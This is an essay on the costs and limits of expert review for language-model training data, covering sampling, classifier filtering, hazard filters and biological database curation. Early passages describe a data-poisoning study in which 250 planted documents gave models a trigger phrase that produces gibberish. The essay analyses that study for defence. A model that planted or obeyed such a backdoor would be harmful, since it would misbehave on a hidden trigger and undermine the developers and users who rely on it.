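A defect that occurs in one document per million has a 0.4 percent chance of turning up in a sample of 4,000. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the defect, reviewers would have to read about three million documents, which would take 157,000 hours and cost $11 million. If the paracetamol page is the only one of its kind among 32 billion documents, it has a one in eight million chance of appearing in a sample of 4,000.

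Even if reviewers found nothing wrong in a sample of 4,000 documents, they could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about one in 1,300 documents in the whole corpus was bad. A corpus of 32 billion documents could still contain about 24 million bad ones.

Reviewing a sample is acceptable for many purposes, since a few bad documents among billions of sound ones will usually do a model little harm. Data poisoning is an exception. Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13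 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents were intended to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

Planting 100 documents did not work, but planting 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. In separate experiments on post-training, the number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

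The study did not test whether the effect would survive commercial post-training, and in a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on more than 120 times as much text as the largest models in the study, so 250 documents might not be enough for a model of that kind. The attack also aimed to produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and more complicated behaviour might require more documents.

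Still, suppose that 250 planted documents are enough. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting even one, reviewers must read a share f of the corpus such that:

1 − (1 − f)²⁵⁰ = 0.95

Reviewers would have to read about 1.2 percent of the corpus, whatever its size. For the study's largest models, that would have taken 160,000 hours and cost $11 million. For 32 trillion tokens, it would take 20 million hours and cost $1.4 billion. A larger corpus does not make a percentage harder to estimate, but the cost of finding a fixed number of planted documents rises in proportion to the size of the corpus.

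Reviewers would also have to recognise a planted document when they read it. Anyone would notice a page of gibberish, but an attacker with a different aim might plant text that looks ordinary. If reviewers recognised only half of the planted documents they read, they would have to read twice as much for the same chance of finding one, which would cost nearly $2.8 billion.

Sampling is much more useful against poisoning in post-training data. If 250 items in a set of 100,000 were planted, specialists who checked a sample of about 1,200 (1.2 percent) would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. At an hour per item, the sample would cost $120,000 to check. If the specialists recognised a planted item, the developer could then pay for a full check.

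### Sampling where errors matter most

Dodge argued in 1942 that inspectors should check the most important features more closely, and check products that did well in earlier inspections less closely. On this principle, reviewers would sample different parts of a corpus separately instead of drawing one sample from the whole.

Suppose that 1 percent of the documents are about medicine, and 1 percent of those contain a dangerous error. A general sample of 4,000 documents would include only about 40 medical ones, and two times out of three none of those would contain such an error. A separate sample of 4,000 medical documents would include about 40 with errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. Reviewing them at a referee's pace would take specialists about 3,600 hours and cost $360,000 at $100 an hour. A developer could afford similar samples for law,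 chemistry and other risky subjects, and much smaller ones for the rest.

If the corpus has 32 billion documents, 3.2 million medical ones contain a dangerous error, and the reviewers have identified only 40 of them. The developer could reject all the medical documents, which would leave the model without medical knowledge, or check whether the errors come mostly from certain websites.

Sampling by source can catch problems that a general sample would probably miss. A website with a million bad pages accounts for only one in every 32,000 documents in the corpus, so a general sample of 4,000 has a 12 percent chance of including any of its pages. Anyone who read 100 pages from that site would see the problem at once, much as Kreutzer and colleagues' volunteers did with the worst corpora. At 750 words a page, reading 100 pages costs about $360, so reviewing the 10,000 largest websites this way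 would cost about $3.6 million.

A sample of 100 pages per site is enough to distinguish good sites from bad ones, but not to distinguish sites of similar quality. If reviewers reject any site with more than five bad pages in 100, a site where 3 percent of pages are bad will fail about 8 percent of the time, and one where 10 percent are bad will pass about 6 percent of the time. Reviewers could read more pages from borderline sites.

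China's rules already include a version of this. A company must sample each source before collecting from it and again afterwards, and refuse any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. In the 2025 standard, a source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an entire open-source dataset. A company that treated a dataset drawn from millions of websites as one source could therefore accept it even if some of those websites contained only illegal or harmful content. The standard also allows companies to use software for the sampling checks. The police bureau now wants companies to grade outside data sources, control them according to their grade, and be able to trace where their data came from.

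### Reviewing sources instead of documents

Reviewers could also judge a website without relying on a sample of its pages, by asking who runs it, who writes for it, whether anyone checks the articles and how it corrects mistakes. Jo and Gebru describe archivists working this way. At $100 an hour, specialists could spend an hour on each of 100,000 websites for $10 million, the same price as checking 100,000 post-training items. A developer could reuse the judgements for later models as long as somebody kept them up to date.

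Choosing sources can also introduce a bias that is hard to detect. Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, describes Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, a curated collection of Chinese text that presumably draws on books, magazines and government documents. Such material could well improve a model's Chinese, since web crawls contain relatively little of it. Curation also serves a political purpose, as Cowhig's title suggests. Reviewers might find nothing wrong with any document they sampled from the finished corpus, because the bias would lie in what the curators had left out. To detect it, they would need the list of rejected sources and the reasons for each rejection.

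Even a good source can contain bad pages, and outsiders can edit some of the most trusted sites. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the Wikipedia text that developers collect. For sites that anyone can edit, a developer could collect only page versions that have stood unchanged for some time, giving the site's editors a chance to undo any damage first.

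## Can software apply expert judgements to the whole corpus?

Software can score every page of a 32-trillion-token corpus for well under $1 million. It learns a standard from judgements on a small share of the pages and applies it to the rest. Experts could supply those judgements for a few million dollars, but so far developers have mostly used language models instead.

### How a classifier learns a standard

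In 2024 Hugging Face used this method to build FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the steps:

1. Write a standard. The team wrote instructions for rating a page's educational value from 0 to 5. They asked for school-level knowledge, so that summaries of research papers would not get the best ratings.
2. Judge a sample. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, rated 460,000 random pages from FineWeb, a general web corpus.
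3. Train a classifier. A much smaller program learned to predict Llama's ratings from each page's embedding. It learned from 410,000 pages, and the team kept the other 50,000 for testing.
4. Score everything. Rating all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of work by an H100, a powerful AI chip.
5. Choose a cut-off. After trying several, the team kept pages rated 3 or higher. These came to 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the total.
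6. Train a model to test the result. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37 percent on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, compared with 33 percent for one trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46 to 57 percent.

The classifier had an F1 score of 82 percent. F1 combines precision (the share of pages the classifier kept that would pass by Llama's ratings) and recall (the share of all passing pages that the classifier kept). If precision and recall were equal, about 18 percent of the pages in FineWeb-Edu would fail by Llama's ratings.

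According to *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), models give inconsistent ratings when asked about "text quality" in general, so the project used narrower questions, such as whether a page was educational or toxic.

A stricter cut-off removes more unsuitable documents but also discards more suitable ones. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a corpus meant to contain nothing beyond fifth-grade level, based on the US Common Core, a standard that education specialists had already written. Its filters kept out nearly all the harder material in two tests, but they also discarded about 60 percent of the suitable documents. A medical filter strict enough to remove nearly every dangerous page would probably lose many sound ones too.

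This process can involve very little human judgement. For *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), people rated 50 pages. The team combined these with 50 translated pages that already had a classifier's scores, and used the set to choose the model that would rate a larger sample. A German project, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), closely followed the FineWeb-Edu method and had a newer Llama model rate 500,000 pages.

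### Twelve labels for 24 trillion tokens

A single score for educational value is of little use to a developer who wants different standards for medicine and fiction. The company Essential AI therefore gave each page 12 labels, including its subject, type, educational level and technical correctness. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes the resulting corpus of 23.6 billion pages, or 24 trillion tokens. A developer can select technically correct medical pages from it, for example, without training a new classifier.

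Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba, first labelled about 105 million pages. Essential AI then trained a model one sixty-fourth the size to imitate it. The small model was 50 times as fast, largely because it wrote an average of 51 tokens about each page instead of 791. Labelling the whole corpus still took roughly 90,000 chip-hours, or about a week on 512 chips.

Essential AI checked the labels against those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a version of a standard measure of agreement called kappa:

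kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. On random pages, the small model scored 0.88 for broad subject and 0.72 for technical correctness. Qwen, the model used to train it, scored 0.52 for correctness, the lowest of its 12 results. Correctness was also DeepSeek-V3's weakest category.

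Models seem to agree readily about a page's topic but much less about its accuracy, which is what a pharmacist would want to know. These figures also compare models only with each other, so all the models could have missed the same error, such as a misplaced zero in a dose.

### Models that edit

A filter that can only keep or drop a whole page will sometimes discard a good article because of the adverts around it. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review pages that common hand-written rules had removed. The model judged 31 to 65 percent of them worth keeping, depending on the rule.

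Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UltraX*, trained a small model to edit pages as well as select them. A larger model first rewrote some sample pages. A program then compared the old and new versions and turned the differences into commands, which the small model learned to write. The commands can keep a page, remove it, delete lines, replace a phrase or insert a line, and another program carries them out. Commands take far fewer tokens than a rewritten page, and they leave a record of every change, which would be useful to a reviewer.

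Zhao and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on text from five corpora. UltraX gave the best average result on each, with relative improvements of more than 2 percent on several. Yu and colleagues tested UltraX on another set of pages. It did slightly worse than FineWeb's simple rules for a model with 400 million parameters, but clearly better for one with 1.4 billion. Their own editing model did better than both at each size.

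UltraX learned mainly to remove clutter and repair formatting, so it probably wouldn't replace "1,500" with "150" on the paracetamol page, though in principle it could. An editing model could also introduce an error into a correct dose, so a pharmacist might usefully search the record of changes for changed numbers.

### Filters for dangerous knowledge

Specialists have had more influence on safety filters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried to stop a model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. For safety, the study used related knowledge that is fairly harmless. Specialists on an earlier project had collected about 24,000 research papers containing such knowledge and 66,000 on general biology. That project's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

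The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter searched each page for 6,178 technical terms that Llama had extracted from the sensitive papers. Pages with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the main corpus, passed without further checks. A classifier then examined the rest. It was trained on about 198,000 documents, of which 37 percent were the specialists' papers. The others were papers that Llama had rewritten in different styles or web pages it had labelled.

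The word list alone caught 98 percent of the sensitive documents in a test set, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Its terms include "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", so it would remove many ordinary medical pages.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more science. The table compares a model trained on everything with two trained on filtered data. For the second filtered model, they used the classifier only in the final stage. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on the two hazard tests.

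| | No filter | Word list only | Word list, with classifier in final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | 0% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Documents removed, final stage | 0% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Hazard test, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard test, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Both filters removed much of the hazardous knowledge with little or no loss of general ability. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material by training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers. However, they could still use dangerous information included in their input. O'Brien has separately warned that filtering alone is "insufficient" for models that anyone can download and modify.

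Using both stages throughout would add 0.83 percent to the arithmetic needed for training, including preparing the classifier. The filtering run took a much larger share of chip time. It occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is about 18 percent of the roughly 15,600 used to train one model. Much of the hardware was presumably waiting for other parts of the process, so a better-organised run could use fewer chip-hours.

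O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a few documents, and less well for general tendencies such as rudeness. This may explain why filtering succeeded here even though, in the earlier experiment, adding abusive 4chan posts made a model easier to clean up.

Anthropic has tested a similar filter for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of classifier on test documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, performed best but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. The team instead used the close runner-up, a much smaller model trained on labelled examples.

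The team also tried combining the two in sequence, but this didn't reduce hazardous knowledge at all, even though Sonnet had done best in the first test. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real web pages. If so, a filter needs to be tested on real pages, which somebody has to label first.

When the small model alone did the filtering, the trained model's accuracy on a hazard test fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would get 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The trained model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, coding or prose. The post does not give the share of documents removed or the cost. Staff checked samples of flagged documents and found that they matched the intended target, but this check cannot show what the filter missed. Anthropic has also cautioned that some dangerous abilities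 may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

More precise filters seem to work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the sum was about 1/30. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. Because filtering can be this effective, a developer with a badly written standard could do a lot of damage. This filter selected text by subject, not accuracy, so it would have deleted the correct dose of paracetamol along with the wrong one.

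### What machine reading costs

A small classifier is unlikely to detect a wrong dose. A leading model probably would, but running one on a whole corpus costs much more. In spring 2026, list prices for a million input tokens ranged from about $0.14 for a cheap model to $5 for one of the strongest. The table applies these prices to DeepSeek-V4's 32 trillion tokens. For the two small classifiers, it assumes that chips rent for $2.50 an hour and that computing time grows in proportion to the amount of text.

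| Reader | Cost of 32 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | $32,000 |
| Essential-Web's labelling model | $300,000 |
| Commercial model at $0.14 per million tokens | $4.5 million |
| Commercial model at $1.74 | $56 million |
| Commercial model at $5 | $160 million |
| Experts at $100 an hour, reading once | $168 billion |

The three commercial figures are too low because they cover only reading the pages. The model also reads its instructions and writes an answer for each page, and developers charge more for writing than for reading. *LittleLearner* estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu at Google's Gemini Flash prices would cost about $46 million. That is about $35 per million tokens of web text, if the dataset has the 1.3 trillion tokens of its first release. At the same rate, 32 trillion tokens would cost $1.1 billion. A developer using its own model would pay only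 for the computing, which should cost less.

It would be more sensible to have a small classifier pick out the medical pages and a strong model check only those. If those pages make up 1 percent of the corpus, the strong model would cost $1.6 million at $5 per million tokens, or about $11 million at *LittleLearner*'s rate. Pharmacists could test the model first by misplacing zeros in the doses on a few hundred correct pages and counting how many of the errors it caught. They should also give it the correct versions, since a model that flags every dose would catch all the errors.

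### Is it still expert review?

AI researchers set FineWeb-Edu's standard and a language model, Llama, rated the sample pages, so the result is hard to call expert review. Replacing Llama with specialists is affordable, though. If the 460,000 sample pages averaged 750 words, specialists paid $100 an hour could read them once for $2.4 million, or review them at a referee's pace for $41 million. The classifier would then imitate people who knew the subject. Their ratings might not lead to a better model, since the filters that matched human judgements most closely in the DataComp-LM experiment were not the most useful.

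A classifier can also learn the wrong features from good ratings. Apple's researchers suspected that classifier scores mainly reflect style or subject, and *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* tested the effect of style. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages to look like Wikipedia articles and was told to keep the information the same. Average scores rose on all three classifiers tested, including FineWeb-Edu's, and between 5 and 7 percent of the pages went from failing to passing.

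Three students also rated each of 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's on the 0-to-5 scale, so part of the problem seems to come from the ratings used to train the classifier. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose scores changed most after rewriting.

A model wrote the pages that gained points, so filters trained on one model's ratings might favour another model's prose. Such a bias would matter more as machine-written text spreads across the web. The experiment can't settle whether it exists, because it doesn't separate the effect of machine writing from the effect of Wikipedia's style.

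Some filters also treat certain writers unfairly. In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. The filter favoured schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas. It also failed to distinguish factually reliable news sites from unreliable ones. In 2024 Li Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on web pages where people describe themselves, and found that some of the filters for English removed more English text from certain parts of the world than from others.

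*Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 more recent automated filters on African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Most were more likely to keep text in mainstream white American English than text in this variety. Similarly, models trained on FineWeb-Edu generally predicted tweets in African American Language less well than models trained on unfiltered FineWeb. The FineWeb-Edu filter also cut back on text about business, law and travel, though nobody intended it to.

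A referee biased against a dialect can harm only a few manuscripts, but a classifier with the same bias applies it to billions of pages. Other developers may then reuse the classifier, as Yu and colleagues did when they used FineWeb-Edu's to decide which discarded pages their editing model should learn to rescue. However, an error in every tenth decision is easy to find by sampling, unlike a single wrong dose.

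### What experts would still do

Experts would be most useful at the start, when somebody has to turn "accurate medical information" into questions that two pharmacists would answer the same way. They should also label enough real pages to test whether the classifier applies the standard correctly. Where the experts disagree, the standard probably needs rewriting before software applies it.

Once the classifier has run, experts should check a random sample of its decisions without being told what it decided. The sample has to include rejected pages so that experts can find any the filter wrongly removed. Specialists could review 2,000 accepted and 2,000 rejected medical pages at a referee's pace for $360,000. If a tenth of the decisions in either group were wrong, the specialists could estimate that group's error rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. The sample should also include enough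 pages from smaller dialects and regions to measure their error rates separately.

Some mistakes will be obvious only to the people they affect, so experts should also hear appeals. A hospital might ask why a filter rejected its patient leaflets, or speakers of a dialect might show that it discards most of their writing. If they were right, the panel could correct the standard and have the software score the corpus again. Rescoring would cost between $32,000 and $300,000 in computing, based on the costs of FineWeb-Edu and Essential-Web, plus the cost of new labels.

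None of these projects describes an appeals process. Appeals would be difficult to run while developers keep their lists of websites secret, because a hospital can't appeal against a decision it doesn't know about. Shops selling dubious supplements would also appeal, and some would rewrite their pages to suit the published standard. If the panel published its rules but kept the classifier private, shops would find it harder to test new wording until something passed.

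## Where has expert curation kept pace with growing data?

Biologists had experts set standards for software to apply long before anyone tried this on web text. Curators review a small part of UniProt, the main protein database, and software annotates a much larger part. Its curators have kept up with the research they consider relevant, but only by ignoring most of what scientists publish. Since 2025, UniProt has removed, or marked for removal, about 185 million entries.

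### Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL

UniProt lists proteins and what is known about each. In the reviewed part, Swiss-Prot, trained biologists read the research on a protein, settle conflicts between papers and write up the result. In the unreviewed part, TrEMBL, software fills in the entries. Swiss-Prot had 576,073 entries on 4 November 2026, according to Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026). TrEMBL should have about 140.6 million, based on the number due to remain after planned removals. Curators have therefore reviewed about one in 245 UniProt entries.

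Expert-curated entries in UniProt influence many of the uncurated ones through rules. Software sorts proteins into families by patterns in their sequences. If experiments have shown what some members of a family do, a rule can give an unstudied member the same name, chemical reaction and location in the cell. *UniProt* (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024) describes this system and a second one that derives its own rules. One recent addition to the second system produced 9,141 rules and almost 120 million predictions. A language model from Google has also named 28 million proteins that UniProt had listed as "uncharacterized".

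Automatic annotation has been much less reliable than expert review. In 2009 Alexandra Schnoes and colleagues checked the recorded functions of enzymes from 37 families. Swiss-Prot had almost no errors for most families, while average error rates in TrEMBL and two other databases ranged from 5 to 63 percent, depending on the group of enzymes. Automatic methods have improved since, but some tasks are still hard. When UniProt invited outside teams to predict which parts of proteins bind metals, every submission had many false positives.

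Biomedical journals publish over a million papers a year, and UniProt's curators fully process only 8,000 to 10,000. In *On expert curation and scalability*, Poux, Arighi and colleagues (2017) argue that the gap is much smaller than it looks, because few of those papers are relevant to UniProt. Two curators independently sorted 500 random papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and agreed on more than 99 percent of them. They found 452 outside UniProt's scope and only 10 worth curating in full. From this, Poux and colleagues estimate that at most 2 to 3 percent of new papers are relevant, and that UniProt covers 35 to 45 percent of those.

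The estimate is based on only ten papers, and its margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points either way, so UniProt might cover nearly all the relevant research or less than a third of it. Poux and colleagues were also judging their own database by their own definition of relevance. They acknowledge that UniProt lacks the resources to actively curate organisms that few scientists study. Their claim that curation is "scalable" applies mainly to humans, mice and other well-studied species.

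In the same study, five curators evaluated 4,680 papers in six months. They could work this quickly because they could usually tell from the abstract whether a paper was relevant, and only 814 papers (17 percent) were both relevant and new to the database. Many of the others repeated known findings, including 77 on a single protein, spastin. At this pace, UniProt would need 27 to 37 curators for the 50,000 to 70,000 papers it evaluates each year.

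Curators have found it harder to keep up with sequences than with papers, because laboratories now routinely sequence whole genomes. UniProt responded by limiting TrEMBL mostly to proteins from one or a few representative genomes per species, while keeping every reviewed entry. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, count 125.9 million entries removed in 2025 and 58.8 million more marked for removal in 2026.

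Many of the removed entries were near-copies. One HIV protein had more than 63,000 entries, over 99 percent of them marked for removal. But archaea, single-celled organisms that often live in extreme places such as hot springs, also lost a large share of their entries. Only 22.6 percent were due to stay, compared with 62.5 percent for animals, plants, fungi and their relatives. The removed sequences are still in an archive, but ordinary searches no longer find them. Trimming a web corpus to a size that experts can manage could similarly remove a disproportionate share of the text in small languages.

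### What curation costs

UniProt costs €14.6 million a year on average, about 70 percent of it for staff, according to CSIL's *The Socio-Economic Value of UniProt* (2025). CSIL puts the annual benefit to users at €373 million to €565 million, at least 25 times the cost. The benefit estimate is much less certain than the cost because it depends on estimates of how much time users save. UniProt (2025) plans to use the study to argue for long-term funding.

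Karp (2016), in *How much does curation cost?*, calculated the cost per article for EcoCyc, a database about the bacterium *E. coli*. Over five years, its curators added 9,606 publications for $2.1 million, or $219 each. Some of the curators worked in Mexico and Australia, and Karp estimates that a team based entirely in the United States would have cost about $320 per article. An earlier study estimated EcoCyc's error rate at 1.4 percent.

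Karp left software, the website and quality assurance out of the cost of curation, because a database needs them however it gets its content. They can cost more than the curation itself. UniProt's whole budget, divided by the number of papers it fully curates, is between €1,460 and €1,825 per paper.

Karp compared the $219 cost of curating a paper with the roughly $250,000 of research funding behind a typical one. Curation adds less than 0.1% to that amount, which makes it an obvious bargain. The comparison doesn't apply to web pages, most of which cost very little to write. DeepSeek-V4's corpus contains as much text as 4.8 billion papers, so curating it at $219 per paper would cost about $1 trillion.

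Curators can cover more articles when they extract less from each one. In 2010 the drug company Pfizer wanted the curators of CTD, a database of chemicals and their effects, to extract links between drugs and diseases from about 100,000 articles. *A CTD–Pfizer collaboration* reports that curators needed 4.2 minutes per article in a trial, compared with about 20 minutes for CTD's usual work, which also covers genes. Five full-time curators were expected to finish in a year.

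Software has sped up some of this work. *Can we replace curation with information extraction software?*, a companion article by Karp, describes a tool that finds sentences about where in a cell a protein occurs. The tool was only moderately accurate, but it made curators 2.5 times as efficient at one database and 10 times as efficient at another. By 2024 UniProt was testing whether language models could write first drafts for curators. *Harnessing automation and AI tools to advance data curation* (Macneil, 2026) summarises an October 2026 meeting of people who run scientific databases. They reported that simple rule-based checks are often enough and easier to set up than AI, and that human oversight is "still essential".

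### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank records the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and had 253,091 entries on 6 May 2026, according to PDBj (2026), its Japanese branch. Scientists deposited 20,974 structures in 2025, and curators review each one (RCSB PDB, *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*).

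Curators at the Protein Data Bank can keep pace with its growth because every entry has the same form. The archive's format defines more than 4,400 kinds of data item, such as the position of an atom. Depositors fill in the items and supply their experimental data, so software can test whether the structure fits the data and whether any atoms are impossibly close together. *Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank* describes how curators check the protein's sequence, the chemistry of any smaller molecules attached to it, and how the protein's parts fit together.

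The US branch of the Protein Data Bank has $49.4 million for 2024 to 2028, or about $9.9 million a year, up from $6.9 million a year over the previous five years (Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed*). Divided among all the structures deposited in 2025, a year's funding would come to about $470 each. The true figure is higher, because branches in Europe, Japan and China share the work and have their own budgets. Determining a structure costs far more, commonly put at around $100,000.

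Google DeepMind used this archive to train AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold2 is probably the best example of expert-checked data making an AI system possible, but it also depended on data that no expert had checked. To make a prediction, it compares the protein with related sequences from several large collections, one of them built from more than 2.4 billion sequences.

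### Volunteers and language data

Attempts to curate text for language models have mostly relied on volunteers. In 2021 and 2022 more than 1,000 researchers joined BigScience, an open project to build a multilingual model called BLOOM. Volunteers suggested sources of text and recorded details such as the language, owner and licence in an online catalogue. The resulting corpus, ROOTS, has 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. About 62 percent came from sources that people chose and documented. The rest came from the web corpus OSCAR, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for each language.

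BLOOM did worse overall on English tests than OPT, a model of similar size from Meta, in a 2022 comparison at Stanford. This is weak evidence about curation, because OPT's training text was mostly English, while only about 30 percent of BLOOM's training set, ROOTS, was. In a clearer test in 2023, Guilherme Penedo and colleagues found that models trained only on carefully filtered web text did better than models trained on The Pile, a popular collection of hand-picked sources. Choosing sources by hand does not always produce a better model, but it may still be worthwhile for legal reasons or for languages that web crawls cover badly.

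Aya, a project led by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, produced post-training data. Over about a year, 2,997 people in 119 countries produced 204,000 examples in 65 languages. They wrote about 139,000 from scratch, corrected or improved another 65,000, and rated each other's work. Each person contributed an average of only 68 examples, and some languages got far more examples than others.

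The Aya model, released in 2024, did better on most tests than mT0, an earlier model with the same pretraining on web text. However, most of Aya's post-training examples were machine translations or older datasets fitted into templates, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the volunteers' work.

The Common Pile, a 2025 dataset, contains eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. More than two dozen researchers, including Kandpal and Raffel, spent about two years on it. They vetted 30 sources and left out those whose licences were unclear. For web pages, software looked for Creative Commons licences, and people then checked the 1,000 websites with the most text. Only 537 passed, so relying on the software alone would have wrongly let in almost half of these sites.

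The team trained two models with seven billion parameters on this text. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size, which were trained on a similar amount of largely unlicensed text. They did worse than the Llama models on everyday common sense, and were well behind newer models trained on many times more data. The larger training run used 2 trillion tokens, a sixteenth of DeepSeek-V4's total. Reviewers had checked whether the text was lawful to use, but nobody had checked its accuracy.

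A corpus with hand-picked sources can still be mostly web text. For *Manacá-1B*, a recent Brazilian project, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) chose legal documents, Wikipedia and part of an existing web collection. The web collection supplied 73 percent of the 20 billion tokens. The model predicted the last word of a passage better than competing models trained on far more text, but it scored close to chance on multiple-choice reasoning, as did other small models.

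### Cyc, written by hand

Cyc was an attempt to do without existing text. Douglas Lenat started it in Texas in 1984, believing that computers lacked common sense because nobody had given them obvious facts, such as that people stay dead once they die. His staff wrote these facts in a formal language that a program could reason with. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 350 person-years, but it was still unfinished when he died in 2023. The writer Yuxi Liu has estimated the total at about $200 million and 2,000 person-years for 30 million statements, which is less than $7 and about seven minutes per statement.

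Cyc found paying customers, and it can show each step of its reasoning, which a language model can't reliably do. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn by reading on its own, but it never reached that point. Its makers published few results on public tests, so a direct comparison with models trained on web text isn't possible. But those models can discuss far more of everyday life, without anyone writing down the facts for them.

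### What made curation work

| Project | Size | What people checked | People and time | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Prot | 576,073 entries | Papers, entries and rules | A few dozen curators, since 1986 | €14.6 million a year for all of UniProt |
| Protein Data Bank | 253,091 structures | Every structure | Staff in four regions, since 1971 | $9.9 million a year for the US branch |
| ROOTS | 1.6 terabytes | Sources and filter settings | Volunteers, about a year | Unpaid work |
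| Aya | 204,000 examples | Every example | 2,997 people, about a year | Mostly unpaid work |
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes | Licences | Over two dozen researchers, about two years | Not published |
| Cyc | 30 million statements | Every statement | 2,000 person-years, from 1984 | About $200 million |

In the projects with the most data, people reviewed sources, licences or rules rather than every item. The projects that successfully checked every item had a few hundred thousand items at most. Cyc, whose staff tried to write millions, fell furthest short of its aim.

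A fixed data format helps the Protein Data Bank a great deal because software can do much of the checking. Swiss-Prot has kept pace without requiring one for its sources, since its curators read ordinary scientific prose and enter only their conclusions in standard fields. A fixed format is also not enough on its own, as Cyc's statements had the strictest format of all and its curation still did not keep pace.

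Steady funding seems to matter more for maintaining a database than for creating one. Volunteers built ROOTS and Aya without steady funding, but a one-off effort doesn't correct errors that people find years later. Swiss-Prot nearly closed in 1996 for lack of funds, according to SIB, the Swiss institute founded two years later to give it stable public support. The US government has funded the Protein Data Bank for more than five decades.

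These are famous projects, and most databases do worse. *Funding knowledgebases* (Gabella, Durinx and Appel, 2018) cites a survey of 153 databases from the early 2000s, more than two thirds of which had funding for only one to five years. Fifteen years later, only 24 percent of the databases were still alive. Gabella and colleagues blame short research grants, which reward new features over upkeep. They propose that funders set aside a fixed share of their grants for databases, and estimate that less than 1 percent would pay for the core ones in the life sciences. Money alone doesn't guarantee success, as Cyc's four decades show.

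Another advantage of the Protein Data Bank is that the people who know the data best put it into the standard form themselves, because journals generally require scientists to deposit a structure before publishing a paper about it. Data journals have similar influence over their authors, but nobody can require the owner of a parents' website to standardize its data.

UniProt's curators can also dismiss 90 percent of papers as irrelevant to proteins, whereas almost nothing is irrelevant to a general chatbot. At 70,000 documents a year, UniProt's team would need about 460,000 years to evaluate a corpus of 32 billion web documents. If 1 percent of those documents were about medicine, checking them at the speed of the Pfizer trial would take 22 million hours and cost $2.2 billion at $100 an hour.

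Still, experts could handle some parts of the web much as UniProt handles proteins, by writing rules for software to apply. A pharmacist's rule against overdoses would catch the paracetamol page if the software read the dose and the child's age correctly. Advice on when a feverish child needs a doctor is at least as important, but it would be much harder to write a rule for it.
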